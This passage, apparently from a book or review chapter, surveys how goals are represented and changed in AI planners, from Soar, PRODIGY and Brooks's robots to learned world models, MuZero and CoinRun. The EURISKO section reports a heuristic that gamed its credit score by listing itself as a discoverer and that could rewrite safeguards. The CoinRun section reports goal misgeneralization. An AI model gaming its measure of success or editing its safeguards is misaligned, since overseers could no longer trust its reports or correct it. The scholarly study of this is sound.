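A program can also learn before it has finished a plan. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes how Soar, a general problem-solving program, does this. Soar's long-term knowledge consists of if-then rules. When the rules don't determine what to do next, Soar creates a subgoal to find out and stores the answer as a new rule, called a chunk. The chunk's conditions are the facts that existed before the subgoal and that Soar examined while working on it, and its action is the subgoal's result.

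Their main example is the Eight Puzzle, a 3×3 frame with eight numbered tiles and one gap. The gap starts at the left of the middle row, and the first subgoal is to get it to the center. Three tiles could slide into the gap, and Soar has no rule for choosing among them, so it creates a further subgoal to evaluate the moves. It finds that moving tile 8 to the left succeeds. The resulting chunk identifies a move as successful if the move puts the gap in the right place and all the tiles that must already be in place are there. Soar didn't need to examine which tile it was moving, so the chunk applies to other tiles too.

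These chunks also work for many new goals. Korf had earlier built a table of 35 macro-operators for solving the puzzle with one final arrangement. To use it for another arrangement with the gap in the center, someone had to renumber the tiles. Soar's chunks compare where a tile is with where it should be, so they don't need this step. If the gap must end up outside the center, Soar needs only two chunks beyond the 61 that cover Korf's table.

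This flexibility depended on how Laird and colleagues represented the puzzle. Korf's program used a list that gave the gap's position first, then tile 1's, then tile 2's. A program can't look up a position in this list without specifying a tile, so any chunks it learned would have included tile numbers. Those chunks would not have applied in many situations where they could have helped, including after the goal changed. Laird and colleagues avoided this by representing tiles, cells and the links between them separately.

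They also supplied the order of the subgoals, which was to place the gap, then tile 1, then tile 2, and so on. Soar was too slow to find some of the longer sequences by itself, so a user guided it through them. If the goal were for the top row to add up to 12, no tile would have a particular place, and the chunks would not apply. Soar would then go back to searching, which is slow but harmless.

Soar could also learn chunks that replaced a series of moves with the final arrangement. For a physical puzzle, this could create "illusions about having done something that was not actually done", so Laird and colleagues turned off this kind of learning.

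### Rules with the goal in their conditions

PRODIGY, a planner from Carnegie Mellon, used means-ends analysis, as STRIPS did. It learned explicit rules for controlling its search. Zito-Wolf's *Book Review* (1991) of Steven Minton's book on the system lists the four choices these rules affect: which state to explore, which goal to work on, which action to use and which objects to use it on. A rule can select, reject or prefer an option. In *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules*, Minton and Carbonell explained that PRODIGY learned from failures and from conflicts between goals as well as from solutions.

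A lecture slide, *Learning Search Control Rules with EBL*, gives a short rule of this type from a later system that Kambhampati, Katukam and Qu built in 1995. In words:

- If part x has to be polished, and x was not polished at the start, do not use rolling to make x cylindrical.

The rule comes from a machine-shop domain, where rolling a part makes it too hot to polish and no action can cool it. The planner could use a lathe instead. The system learns the rule by analyzing why an attempt to roll the part failed.

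The rule applies only when the part has to be polished. If the user no longer cares about polish, the planner can roll the part without anyone editing the rule. This improves on the hearts rule, which didn't include the goal that justified it.

However, the rule also depends on the action model, and its conditions don't reflect this. Suppose someone adds an action for cooling parts. The planner could now roll a part, cool it and polish it, but the rule would still reject rolling. The planner would have to relearn the rule, or at least check whether the old explanation still held. So people can safely change the goal but not the actions. Macro-operators have a similar problem, because a stored sequence keeps the old requirements when someone changes one of its actions.

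### When correct rules slow the planner down

A rule can be correct and still not be worth having, because the planner has to check whether it applies at each relevant decision. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, stated that the total benefit of using a rule must exceed the total cost of testing it. Minton called the difficulty of meeting this condition the utility problem, and measured a rule's utility roughly as follows:

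utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of checking it

Suppose a rule takes 2 milliseconds to check and saves 100 milliseconds when it applies. It saves an average of 3 milliseconds per decision if it applies to one decision in 20, but adds an average of 1 millisecond if it applies to only one in 100. A change in the goals people set could easily cause such a drop, and the planner would then run faster without the rule, even though the rule would still be true.

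PRODIGY tracked how much time each rule took and how much it saved, and discarded rules that took more time than they saved. According to Zito-Wolf, it typically kept only about 20% of them. Minton tested it on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling machine-shop jobs. The remaining rules made PRODIGY two to three times as fast, close to the improvement from hand-written rules. In two of the three domains, they also did better than macro-operators. PRODIGY evaluated the rules on practice problems before the final test, so the goals in those problems influenced which rules it kept.

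Zito-Wolf asked why the speedup wasn't greater, since the time needed for uninformed search can grow exponentially. In *A Reply to Zito-Wolf's Book Review of Learning Search Control Knowledge* (1991), Minton explained that PRODIGY without learned rules often reached the experiments' time limit on larger problems, so the results didn't show how long it would have taken. The measured speedup is therefore probably too low for the hardest problems.

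The results also depended partly on facts that people supplied about each domain, which helped PRODIGY simplify its learned rules and make them faster to check. When Minton removed those facts from the blocks world, performance after learning fell by about 30%, though it was still significantly better than without learning.

Learning from failure was generally more useful than learning from success in these experiments. Minton's example of a rule learned from failure is "Don't try to stack a block on itself", which has the same explanation for every block. A successful plan for clearing a block is harder to generalize, because the planner has to repeat a step for each block on top, and the explanation gets longer with each repetition. In *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (1990), Oren Etzioni argued that PRODIGY's learning relied on finding explanations without such repetition. He also predicted that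 a program called STATIC, which analyzes the domain without solving example problems, could match PRODIGY in some cases. In those cases, the useful knowledge was already in the domain description, and solving problems was just one way to extract it.

Other researchers found that learning could make planners slower overall. *COMPOSER*, which describes a learning system that uses probability to decide which rules to keep, cites four studies in which this happened.

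### Plans for every situation

PRODIGY still received a goal and searched for a plan, even if its rules made the search short. Some researchers wanted to remove the search because a robot might not have time for it while the world changed around it.

Marcel Schoppers proposed "universal plans" in 1987. Before the robot starts, a program takes a goal and an action model, works backward from the goal, and produces a reaction for every possible situation. Schoppers imagined a blocks world with a mischievous baby who interferes with the blocks. An ordinary plan fails when a block isn't where it should be, but a universal plan already includes a reaction to that situation.

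For the three-block goal of A on B and B on C, a universal plan can be quite short. The robot uses the first line that applies:

| Situation | Reaction |
|---|---|
| A is on B and B is on C | Stop |
| C is not on the table | Move the top block of C's stack to the table |
| B is on C | Move A onto B |
| A is on B or C | Move the top block of A's stack to the table |
| Anything else | Move B onto C |

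These five lines cover all 13 arrangements, so the robot never has to search. If the baby takes A off the tower, the robot follows the third line and puts it back.

Every line of the rule table depends on the goal. To build a tower with C on B and B on A, we can swap the letters A and C throughout. But if we want A and B side by side on the table with C on A, we need a different rule table. We can change the goal by running the compiler again, but a robot that has only the finished rule table can't do this by itself.

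Matthew Ginsberg objected in 1989 that most universal plans would be far too large. Ten true-or-false facts give 1,024 possible situations. Even if the robot has only two actions, there are 2^1,024 ways to assign an action to each situation, and only a tiny fraction of these have a compact description. A table listing an action for every arrangement of ten blocks would need almost 59 million entries.

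This is a strong objection to storing arbitrary reactions, but planners don't need those. The table above is short because the same considerations apply to many arrangements. Schoppers made a similar reply. David Chapman, who had proved TWEAK correct, responded with a program called Blockhead, which solved Ginsberg's challenge problem of stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The exchange left open how many practical goals have such compact solutions.

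### Goals that only the designer needs

In 1988 Leslie Kaelbling described a compiler called Gapps, which turned goals into circuits for controlling robots. A person supplied the top-level goal and rules for reducing it to simpler ones. Suppose the goal is to reach a charger, and the rules say to drive forward if the robot is facing it and to turn otherwise. Gapps produces a list of conditions and actions:

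- If the robot is at the charger, stop.
- If it is facing the charger, drive forward.
- Otherwise, turn.

Another program then converts this list into a circuit that responds to its inputs within a fixed time, which a planner that searches usually can't guarantee. Kaelbling therefore treated a goal as a specification for the designer, and the robot didn't need to store it.

Gapps could also combine goals. An action didn't have to specify every output, so one goal might determine how the wheels moved while another controlled a speaker. If two goals required incompatible actions, the designer could give one priority.

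This approach keeps the goal separate in the source code, but not in the robot. A designer who wants the robot to go to a door can edit the goal and recompile it, if the reduction rules cover doors. Someone with only the circuit would have to infer the goal from the wiring. Designers can leave part of the goal open, for example by compiling the goal of going to whatever place the latest command names. The place can then change while the robot is running, but traveling to it is still built into the circuit. Like HTN methods, the reduction rules may also provide no way to reach a goal that the robot's actions could achieve.

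### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks went further and built robots without writing a goal for a compiler to turn into rules. *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) describes a robot built in layers, each connecting sensors to motors. The first layer avoids obstacles, the second makes the robot wander, and the third sends it toward distant places. Each layer works with the ones below it, and no central program chooses between goals.

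Like Haugeland, Brooks objected that symbolic AI had neglected perception. Shakey could work from a list of facts because researchers had prepared its rooms to be easy to see. Brooks wanted robots to use the world as its own model, looking again whenever they needed information. A robot's purpose was implicit in its control layers, so it needed no explicit goal.

Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, wandered around offices collecting soda cans. Its hand closed whenever something interrupted a beam between its fingers, and the arm then pulled back. If a person handed Herbert a can, it carried on as if it had found the can itself, because it had no plan to check or revise.

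It is hard to say exactly what someone would have to change to make Herbert collect cups, beyond the shape its vision system looks for and perhaps how its arm approaches and its hand grips. Each of these parts describes the objects, controls the movement and helps determine what the robot achieves. People could rebuild Herbert for cups, but not by replacing a goal. A similar question arises about where the goal is in trained networks that plan internally.

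In *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), the philosopher David Kirsh objected that this approach would not extend to tasks that depend on things a robot can't currently perceive. For example, a robot might need to remember an object in another room or compare actions it hasn't taken. Brooks's robots showed that useful behavior doesn't require an explicit goal, but in most of their tasks the surroundings indicated what to do next.

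### EURISKO and its measure of success

Search can also change the goal if the program has access to it. This happened in EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat described in 1983. EURISKO looked for new concepts and heuristics in several fields, including mathematics and the design of fleets for a space-battle game. It could design changes to itself because its heuristics could create and modify other heuristics. Laird and colleagues contrasted it with Soar, whose learning mechanism was fixed.

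Each heuristic had a number representing its worth. EURISKO raised this number when the heuristic helped produce something valuable, and it tended to use heuristics with high numbers. One of the first heuristics it created soon reached almost the highest possible worth, but Lenat couldn't see what useful work it was doing. The heuristic was getting credit for discoveries it hadn't contributed to, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable new conjecture.

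EURISKO's heuristics could modify the list of discoverers, which determined how much credit each heuristic received. A STRIPS plan can't rewrite its test for success in this way, because it can only change the facts in a state, and the goal isn't one of those facts. Lenat wanted EURISKO to be able to improve as much of itself as possible, but this freedom also made its measure of success easy to corrupt.

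The problem was hard to fix because the heuristics could modify EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually put a small part of the program in code that the heuristics could not modify.

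## Planning with learned world models

Some learned systems bring back the layout that universal plans and Brooks's robots gave up. They replace the handwritten action model with a world model, a neural network that has learned to predict how actions change a situation. A function measures how far a predicted situation is from the goal, and a search looks for actions that make this distance small. The user often specifies the goal with a picture and can change it by supplying another. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the usual claim that a learned model "can in principle be paired with new rewards, goals, or planners". In practice, the pairing often works for nearby goals and fails for distant ones, even when the model's predictions are good.

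### One planning step

LeWorldModel (LeWM), which Lucas Maes and colleagues released in 2026, is a compact example. One of its test environments is TwoRoom, where an agent moves around a flat arena and a wall with a doorway separates the two rooms. LeWM has an encoder, which turns an image into an embedding (a list of 192 numbers), and a predictor, which estimates the next embedding from the present one and an action. With typical settings, a planning step goes like this:

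1. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into embeddings. The goal's embedding is z_goal.
2. The search draws 300 random plans. Each has five actions, and each action lasts five time steps, so a plan covers 25 steps.
3. The predictor applies each plan's actions in turn, which gives a predicted final embedding, ẑ_T.
4. The planner computes each plan's cost by adding up the squared differences between the two embeddings: cost = ‖ẑ_T − z_goal‖².
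5. The search keeps the 30 cheapest plans and draws 300 new ones that resemble them. It does this for 30 rounds.
6. The agent carries out the resulting plan, takes a new image and starts again.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) samples a set of plans, keeps the best ones, and samples the next set near those. Suppose one number describes the situation, the goal is 7, and four plans end at 1, 4, 6 and 9. Their squared distances from the goal are 36, 9, 1 and 4. If the search keeps the best two, which end at 6 and 9, the next round concentrates on plans that end near their average, 7.5.

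The goal affects only the cost, so nobody has to retrain the encoder or the predictor when the picture changes.

### When the cost stops pointing to the goal

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) examined a reproduction of LeWM in TwoRoom. The planner reached 47 of 50 goals (94%) that were 25 steps away in a recording, but only 13 of 50 (26%) that were 100 steps away, even with three times as long to reach them.

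Prediction errors build up over time, so the predictor is the obvious suspect. But when Singh ran it on recorded actions, its error 75 steps ahead was still only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. The planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead. Singh then compared embedding distance with true distance for 7,140 pairs of positions. These are some of the averages:

| True distance (arena units) | Mean embedding distance |
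|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

Beyond about 80 units the distance hardly changes, and beyond about 120 it falls slightly, so the planner can lower its cost by moving away from the goal. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started.

The embeddings did contain the agent's position, and a simple linear formula could recover it with an average error of 1.7 units. Singh tried two replacement objectives. The first was the distance between positions decoded with this formula. The second used a small network, trained on recorded episodes, to estimate how many steps apart two images were. The encoder, predictor and search stayed the same. The table gives success rates for goals 100 steps away, using Singh's model and the weights that LeWM's developers released.

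| Cost | Singh's model | Developers' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Squared embedding distance | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| Estimated number of steps | 98% | 34% |

The step estimate tracks straight-line distance less closely than the decoded positions do, but it accounts for the wall. When the wall lies between two points, the estimate is 24% higher than for equally distant points on the same side, while squared embedding distance is 4% lower. The step estimate did worse with the developers' weights because their predictor's imagined embeddings drift further from those of real images. Training it on imagined embeddings as well didn't close the gap.

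These results come from one simple environment, with 50 episodes per comparison and one training run per model. Among the three models with accuracy figures, the least accurate was the best long-distance planner, but the developers' weights had the worst success rate and only the middle prediction error. Singh therefore overstates the pattern in reporting that long-distance success ran in the opposite order to prediction accuracy across four models, one of which has no accuracy figure.

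Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a useful planning objective, because two equally exact world models can differ in which of two goals is nearer, as Sommer and Schilling (2026) proved in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and, relative to the present state, goal 1 is at (1, 0) and goal 2 is at (0, 2), so goal 1 is nearer. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 in the encoder and adjusting the predictor to match keeps every prediction exact but puts goal 1 at distance 10, so goal 2 becomes nearer.

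In the paper's own TwoRoom tests with goals 100 steps away, using a learned estimate of the remaining steps as the cost raised CEM's success rate from 13.3% to 73.0% with the LeWM world model. With PLDM, another world model, the rate fell from 52.0% to 49.3%, so a learned cost doesn't reliably improve CEM's success rate.

But a learned cost can work for goals outside its training. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) trained a small network to adjust the embeddings before the planner compares them. Training began with starting positions near each goal, where the original cost worked, and gradually moved farther away. The network learned to give later images on successful routes a lower cost than earlier ones. On ten new goals per environment, success rose from 54% to 98% in DotWall, which also has two rooms,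 and from 82% to 96% in a U-shaped maze. Like TLPlan's rule about good blocks, the adjusted cost was specific to a domain but applied to different goals within it.

### A perfect predictor that never moves

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Aim Short to Reach Far* that scoring plans by their distance to the final goal can keep a planner still forever, even if its predictions are exact and its search always finds the best-scoring plan.

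Their example is a curved track. Position s on the track is the point (s, s²), and the goal is at s = 2. Each action moves the agent forward by at most 1/8, and the planner considers five actions at a time, so it can advance s by at most 5/8. The cost is the squared straight-line distance to the goal:

D(s) = (s − 2)² + (s² − 4)²

| s | Point on the track | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | (−1.5, 2.25) | 15.3 |
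| −0.875 | (−0.875, 0.77) | 18.7 |
| −0.25 | (−0.25, 0.06) | 20.6 |
| 0.375 | (0.375, 0.14) | 17.5 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 10.0 |
| 1.625 | (1.625, 2.64) | 2.0 |
| 2 | (2, 4) | 0 |

The track runs down to the bottom of the curve before it climbs to the goal. From s = −1.5, every forward move within reach raises the cost, so the best-scoring plan is to stay put. Replanning gives the same result. If the agent can also move backward, it gets stuck at about s = −1.71 instead. But if the planner targets the next row of the table each time, the agent reaches the goal in six plans.

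Planners that counted unmet goal facts in the three-block problem had similar trouble, because the best first move achieved none of them. Liu and colleagues' proof depends on the short search. From s = −1.5, a planner that looked 17 actions ahead would find a plan with a lower cost than staying still. But a longer search has many more plans to consider, and a learned predictor's errors build up over more steps.

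Liu and colleagues developed Anchored Planning, which gives the planner nearby targets. It searches the world model's training recordings for a stretch whose first image resembles the current one and whose last image resembles the goal. The planner then aims for the image five actions into that stretch. They tested the method with LeWM on TwoRoom, two robot-arm tasks and PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. Each task had 128 start-goal pairs, with the start and goal 100 to 150 actions apart. In some runs, they displaced the start by taking five unrelated actions first.

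| Method | Mean success, normal starts | Mean success, displaced starts |
|---|---|---|
| CEM, aiming at the final goal | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| LeWM's own planner | 26.6% | 26.9% |
| CEM, aiming at a recorded image | 59.8% | 55.1% |
| Replaying the closest recorded actions | 83.0% | 65.6% |
| Predicting which of eight recorded action sequences ends nearest the recorded image | 83.8% | 72.3% |

More search didn't make up for the final goal being a poor target. On every task, two rounds of CEM with the recorded target beat 30 rounds with the final goal. Search may also be unnecessary. *INTACT* (Sun, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to produce actions directly from the goal image, and it succeeded in 95.61% of tests, compared with 80.86% for CEM with the same trained models.

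The replay results make Anchored Planning look less impressive. Where the recordings included actions, repeating the closest match did almost as well from normal starts as using the world model to choose. Prediction helped more from displaced starts, especially in PushT, where it raised success from 18.0% to 47.7%. The method also needed to know how many actions separated the start from the goal, which a user with a new goal may not know. It used this number to look for shorter and shorter stretches as the agent advanced. When Liu and colleagues kept the length fixed, the last method's success from normal starts fell from 83.8% to 9.6%.

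### One number as objective and guide

Symbolic planners have a goal test as well as a heuristic, so a bad heuristic can waste time but can't make the planner accept a plan that fails. LeWM's planner uses a single cost both to guide the search and to judge plans. It returns the lowest-cost plan it has found, however far that plan ends from the goal. In the experiments, a simulator tested success separately, for example by checking whether the agent was within 16 units of the goal in TwoRoom, but the planner had no access to the result while choosing its actions.

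Singh's three costs should all be lowest when the agent reaches the goal, so they describe much the same objective. They differ mainly in how they rank the states before it. The estimated number of steps is a heuristic in the traditional sense, and replacing the original cost with it improved the search without changing the goal. Anchored Planning separates the objective from the search in another way, by using the nearby image to choose actions while still judging success by the final goal.

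When a planner uses the same number to represent its objective and to guide its search, failures are harder to diagnose. An agent that moves away from its goal because that number guides the search poorly can look like an agent with a different goal.

A goal image can also specify more than the user wants. In the cube task, success depends only on the cube's position, but the image may show the robot's gripper too. The cost might then favor a plan that puts the gripper where the image shows it over one that moves the cube.

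### Models that learn with a single reward

LeWM's planner can accept new goal images because the model learns to predict image embeddings without a task reward. Many other world models learn to predict a particular reward while learning how the environment works. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) tested what happens when only the reward changes.

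Researchers trained DreamerV3, which learns a policy from situations simulated by its world model, to reach the middle of one room in a four-room map, then moved the goal to the opposite room. They tested small and large maps in 2D and 3D, plus Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to target positions. They first relabeled DreamerV3's old recordings with the new reward and trained a new reward predictor and policy, but it did not adapt in any of the five environments. When they let the whole world model change too, it adapted only in the small 2D map.

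Their alternative adds a component that predicts chosen properties, such as the agent's coordinates, and calculates the reward from those alone. If the goal is the square (x_g, y_g), the probability of a reward is:

P(x = x_g) × P(y = y_g)

A user replaces the goal by changing its coordinates, x_g and y_g. Tamassia and colleagues then trained a new policy inside the learned model, without further contact with the environment. The system adapted to all five new tasks if its original training had included correct coordinates for every situation. It could also search for a plan without more training. The search solved 75.6% of the test problems, compared with 79.3% for the same search in a perfect simulator.

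The comparison with DreamerV3 is imperfect because DreamerV3 had not reliably learned the original task in Sokoban or on the large 2D map. The alternative also needs someone to choose the properties in advance. If these include only coordinates, a user can't ask the agent to face north, just as the blocks-world user couldn't ask for a red block.

### Value equivalence

Some world models learn only as much about the environment as they need to predict rewards and values. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. If v is the current estimate of this value, the agent can improve it by looking one step ahead:

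updated v(s) = expected value of [r + γ v(s′)]

This expression is a Bellman update, where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the expectation depends on the agent's policy. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) defined two models as value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same update for each policy paired with each function.

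Suppose a robot can go left to a red room or right to a blue room. There is no immediate reward, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and both rooms are worth 5. The update gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for either direction. A model that swaps the rooms gives the same values, so it is value equivalent to the correct one. If the user then wants the robot in the red room, that room is worth 10 and the blue one is worth 0. Going left is now worth 9, but the swapped model gives 0 for left and 9 for right, so a robot planning with it goes right.

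This freedom to be wrong is useful when the model's purpose is fixed. Grimm and colleagues found that value-equivalent models led to better policies than models of the same limited capacity trained to predict the next state. They also proved that adding policies or functions to the sets that define equivalence can only reduce the number of acceptable models, until only the correct one is left.

When the rewards are known, the model's remaining freedom has an upper limit. For example, with ten states, four actions and policies that cover all the actions, the limit is 360 dimensions for one value function, 200 for five independent functions and 0 for ten. A new goal usually brings new value functions, so a model that has had to fit many different ones is more likely to be right about the new goal too.

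### What MuZero's model supports

MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is the best-known system with a model of roughly this kind. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets a variant of its training in these terms. MuZero's model predicts rewards, values and the program's own likely moves, but doesn't have to predict what the next board or screen will look like.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examines 80 MuZero agents trained on two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on the Atari game Breakout. It compares the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions produced. For the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over short sequences but grew with length. For other sequences, the error was larger the less likely the agent was to choose them. In Cart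 Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also badly misjudged policies that the same agent learned later. This effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because the test covered only five steps.

MuZero's search normally favors moves suggested by a learned policy. Jinke He and colleagues removed this preference and replaced the learned values with random play inside the learned model. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it partly worked, but much less well than the same search with the true rules. When they restored the policy's suggestions, planning did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

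The suggestions therefore act as search control knowledge, but they also keep the search to actions for which the model is accurate. TLPlan's rules didn't need to do this, because its action model was equally accurate wherever the planner searched. All these tests kept the original reward. A new goal would be harder, since it could require unfamiliar actions and a reward the model had never learned to predict.

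Later work suggests that the problem depends on the game. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a decoder that turns MuZero's internal states into images. Go positions stayed recognizable over short predictions, while moving objects in Atari games often blurred or disappeared. In both, the images were worse for unfamiliar situations. The search averages many value estimates, which cancels some of the errors. More search improved play in Go and Gomoku, but play in Breakout and Ms. Pacman got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations per move.

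In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) found that MuZero's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, does not always lead to the correct model and value function as normally used. They proposed corrections, but training must still cover the values and actions that a new goal involves.

### What training has to include

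A learned planner's goal can be replaced only if the model's training covered more than the original goal required. The model has to represent whatever the new goal refers to, and it may not if it learned only to predict one reward. Its training data also has to include the kinds of action the new goal needs, because a model that predicts accurately for one policy may be inaccurate for another.

The cost function must be trained or designed separately from the predictor. In the 2026 experiments, it worked best when it took the goal as an input and reflected how hard it was to get from one situation to another. FF calculates such an estimate from the action model for any goal in its language. A learned cost function depends on past experience, so it can guide the search poorly when a user supplies an unusual picture as the goal, even if the predictor is accurate.

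An agent can prepare for unknown goals by training its world model before there is any task reward. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) tests this with several rewards for a simulated walker and finds that the best choice of world model depends on the type of observation. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a review, finds the strongest evidence for transfer when an agent first trains without a reward, is then told a new reward, and acts in an environment that still works the same way. The evidence it reviews does not establish that one agent can keep learning this way and use what it has learned when a new goal appears without notice.

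## Networks trained end to end: finding and changing a goal inside them

LeWM's planner has a separate input for the goal image, so a user can change the goal by supplying a new image. A network trained end to end may have no such input. It turns an observation directly into an action, and a single training process sets all its weights. In reinforcement learning, this process makes actions more likely if they led to more reward. The reward function is part of the training program, and the finished network runs without it. Kaelbling's robots didn't store their goals either, but a designer could edit the goal in the source code and recompile it. The equivalent for a trained network is more training. To change the goal more directly, someone would have to work out what it is and which part of the network, if any, represents it.

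McCarthy and Hayes warned in 1969 that an evolved program its designer did not understand "might get out of control". Simulated evolution had achieved little by then, and they preferred to build intelligence by understanding it. Their warning also applies to networks trained end to end. Reinforcement learning works differently from natural selection, but it also favors successful behavior, and people still have to find out what produces that behavior.

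### One policy, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that watching what an agent does isn't enough to find its goal, even for an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation. They wrote about inferring people's preferences, but the mathematics applies to any policy. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which here means any rule that turns a reward function into a policy π. A pair fits the agent if p(R) = π.

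Suppose a robot at a junction always turns right, toward a blue room, and never left, toward a red one. At least three pairs fit:

- The robot takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Right is worth 1 and left is worth 0.
- The robot perversely takes the action with the lowest reward. Right is worth −1 and left is worth 0.
- The robot turns right whatever the rewards are. Both actions are worth 0, so it has no goal at all.

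Watching the robot at more junctions doesn't help, because the same three constructions work for a policy of any size. But they predict different results if someone replaces the reward function:

| Explanation | New reward: left 1, right 0 | New reward: right 1, left 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest reward | left | right |
| Takes the lowest reward | right | left |
| Ignores rewards | right | right |

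Behavior under the old goal therefore doesn't show whether the goal is replaceable.

Preferring simpler explanations probably does not rule out the perverse one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, and all three explanations need little more than that. A realistic account of a person, with particular values and biases, is probably longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward in that account adds only a couple of minus signs, so an account of a person with the opposite values is about as simple. This part of the argument is not fully rigorous, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that favors the right answer.

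Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer trying to infer an agent's goal needs assumptions about how rational the agent is or what it values, and that behavior alone can't supply them. But their observer sees only the agent's policy. An engineer with access to a network can also see how it computes its actions, and can change one part to see what happens.

### What an agent needs to know to accept many goals

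*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that takes goals as input and can reach a wide enough range of them must have learned a world model, which is encoded in its policy. This doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann, because Richens and colleagues assume that the observer knows the goal and that the agent is competent.

The theorem applies when the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and the agent can observe all of it and get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

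The proof extracts the agent's model from its choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways: the door opens at most k times in ten presses, or it opens more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these, and a competent agent picks whichever is more likely. When k is 6, it picks "more than 6", which has a 65% chance, and when k is 7, it picks "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. From this switch we can infer, without looking inside the agent, that the door opens about two-thirds of the time.

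If P is the true probability of some result of an action, the error in the extracted estimate is at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.11 for goals with 50 subgoals and 0.03 for goals with 500. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the average error still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

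The theorem doesn't hold for agents that only have to achieve goals with their next action. Such an agent can be optimal even if nothing about the environment's probabilities can be inferred from its policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can observe only part of their environment.

The theorem suggests that robots can use the world as its own model, as Brooks had hoped, only for a limited range of goals. It fits Grimm and colleagues' finding that a model can be wrong in fewer ways when it must serve more value functions. But the theorem shows only that the policy contains the information. The agent may not use it to plan, and the theorem doesn't apply to a network that learned to pursue one fixed reward.

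### CoinRun and its successors

The best-known evidence about such networks comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to instil.

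STRIPS would have handled the moved coin easily, because its goal would refer to the coin and only the fact giving the coin's position would change. In CoinRun's training levels, getting the coin and going right earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor learning one goal over the other.

When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of training levels, agents were much more likely to go for it in the test, and more randomization helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. The agents could already run and jump past obstacles, so moving the coin probably changed what they pursued more than what they could do.

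Langosco and colleagues also examined the two parts of their CoinRun network, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there made no noticeable difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it in all 114 trials where it got that far. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, although training had not rewarded moving right or reaching the wall.

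The finished agent acts without using the critic, so editing the critic's estimates after training would not redirect the agent. This makes the network's goal harder to find, because the critic evaluates situations and so seems the obvious place to look.

Langosco and colleagues distinguished a wrong goal from a lack of ability by comparing two explanations of an agent's movements. Either the agent was pursuing some reward, or it was following an arbitrary rule for each situation. In a small grid, an agent that reliably went to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while one that got lost from a new starting point had a 7% probability. The test avoids the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann identified by assuming how goal-directed agents behave.

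*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) argues that ordinary training gives too little weight to rare situations that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute. If the coin is away from the wall in one level out of 1,000, and the agent gets no reward there, its average reward falls by only 0.1%. Minimax regret training prioritizes that level because it concentrates on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. The paper calls this a promising way to prevent misgeneralization, but it can help only if the training environment can produce such levels.

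### Training the same network on another goal

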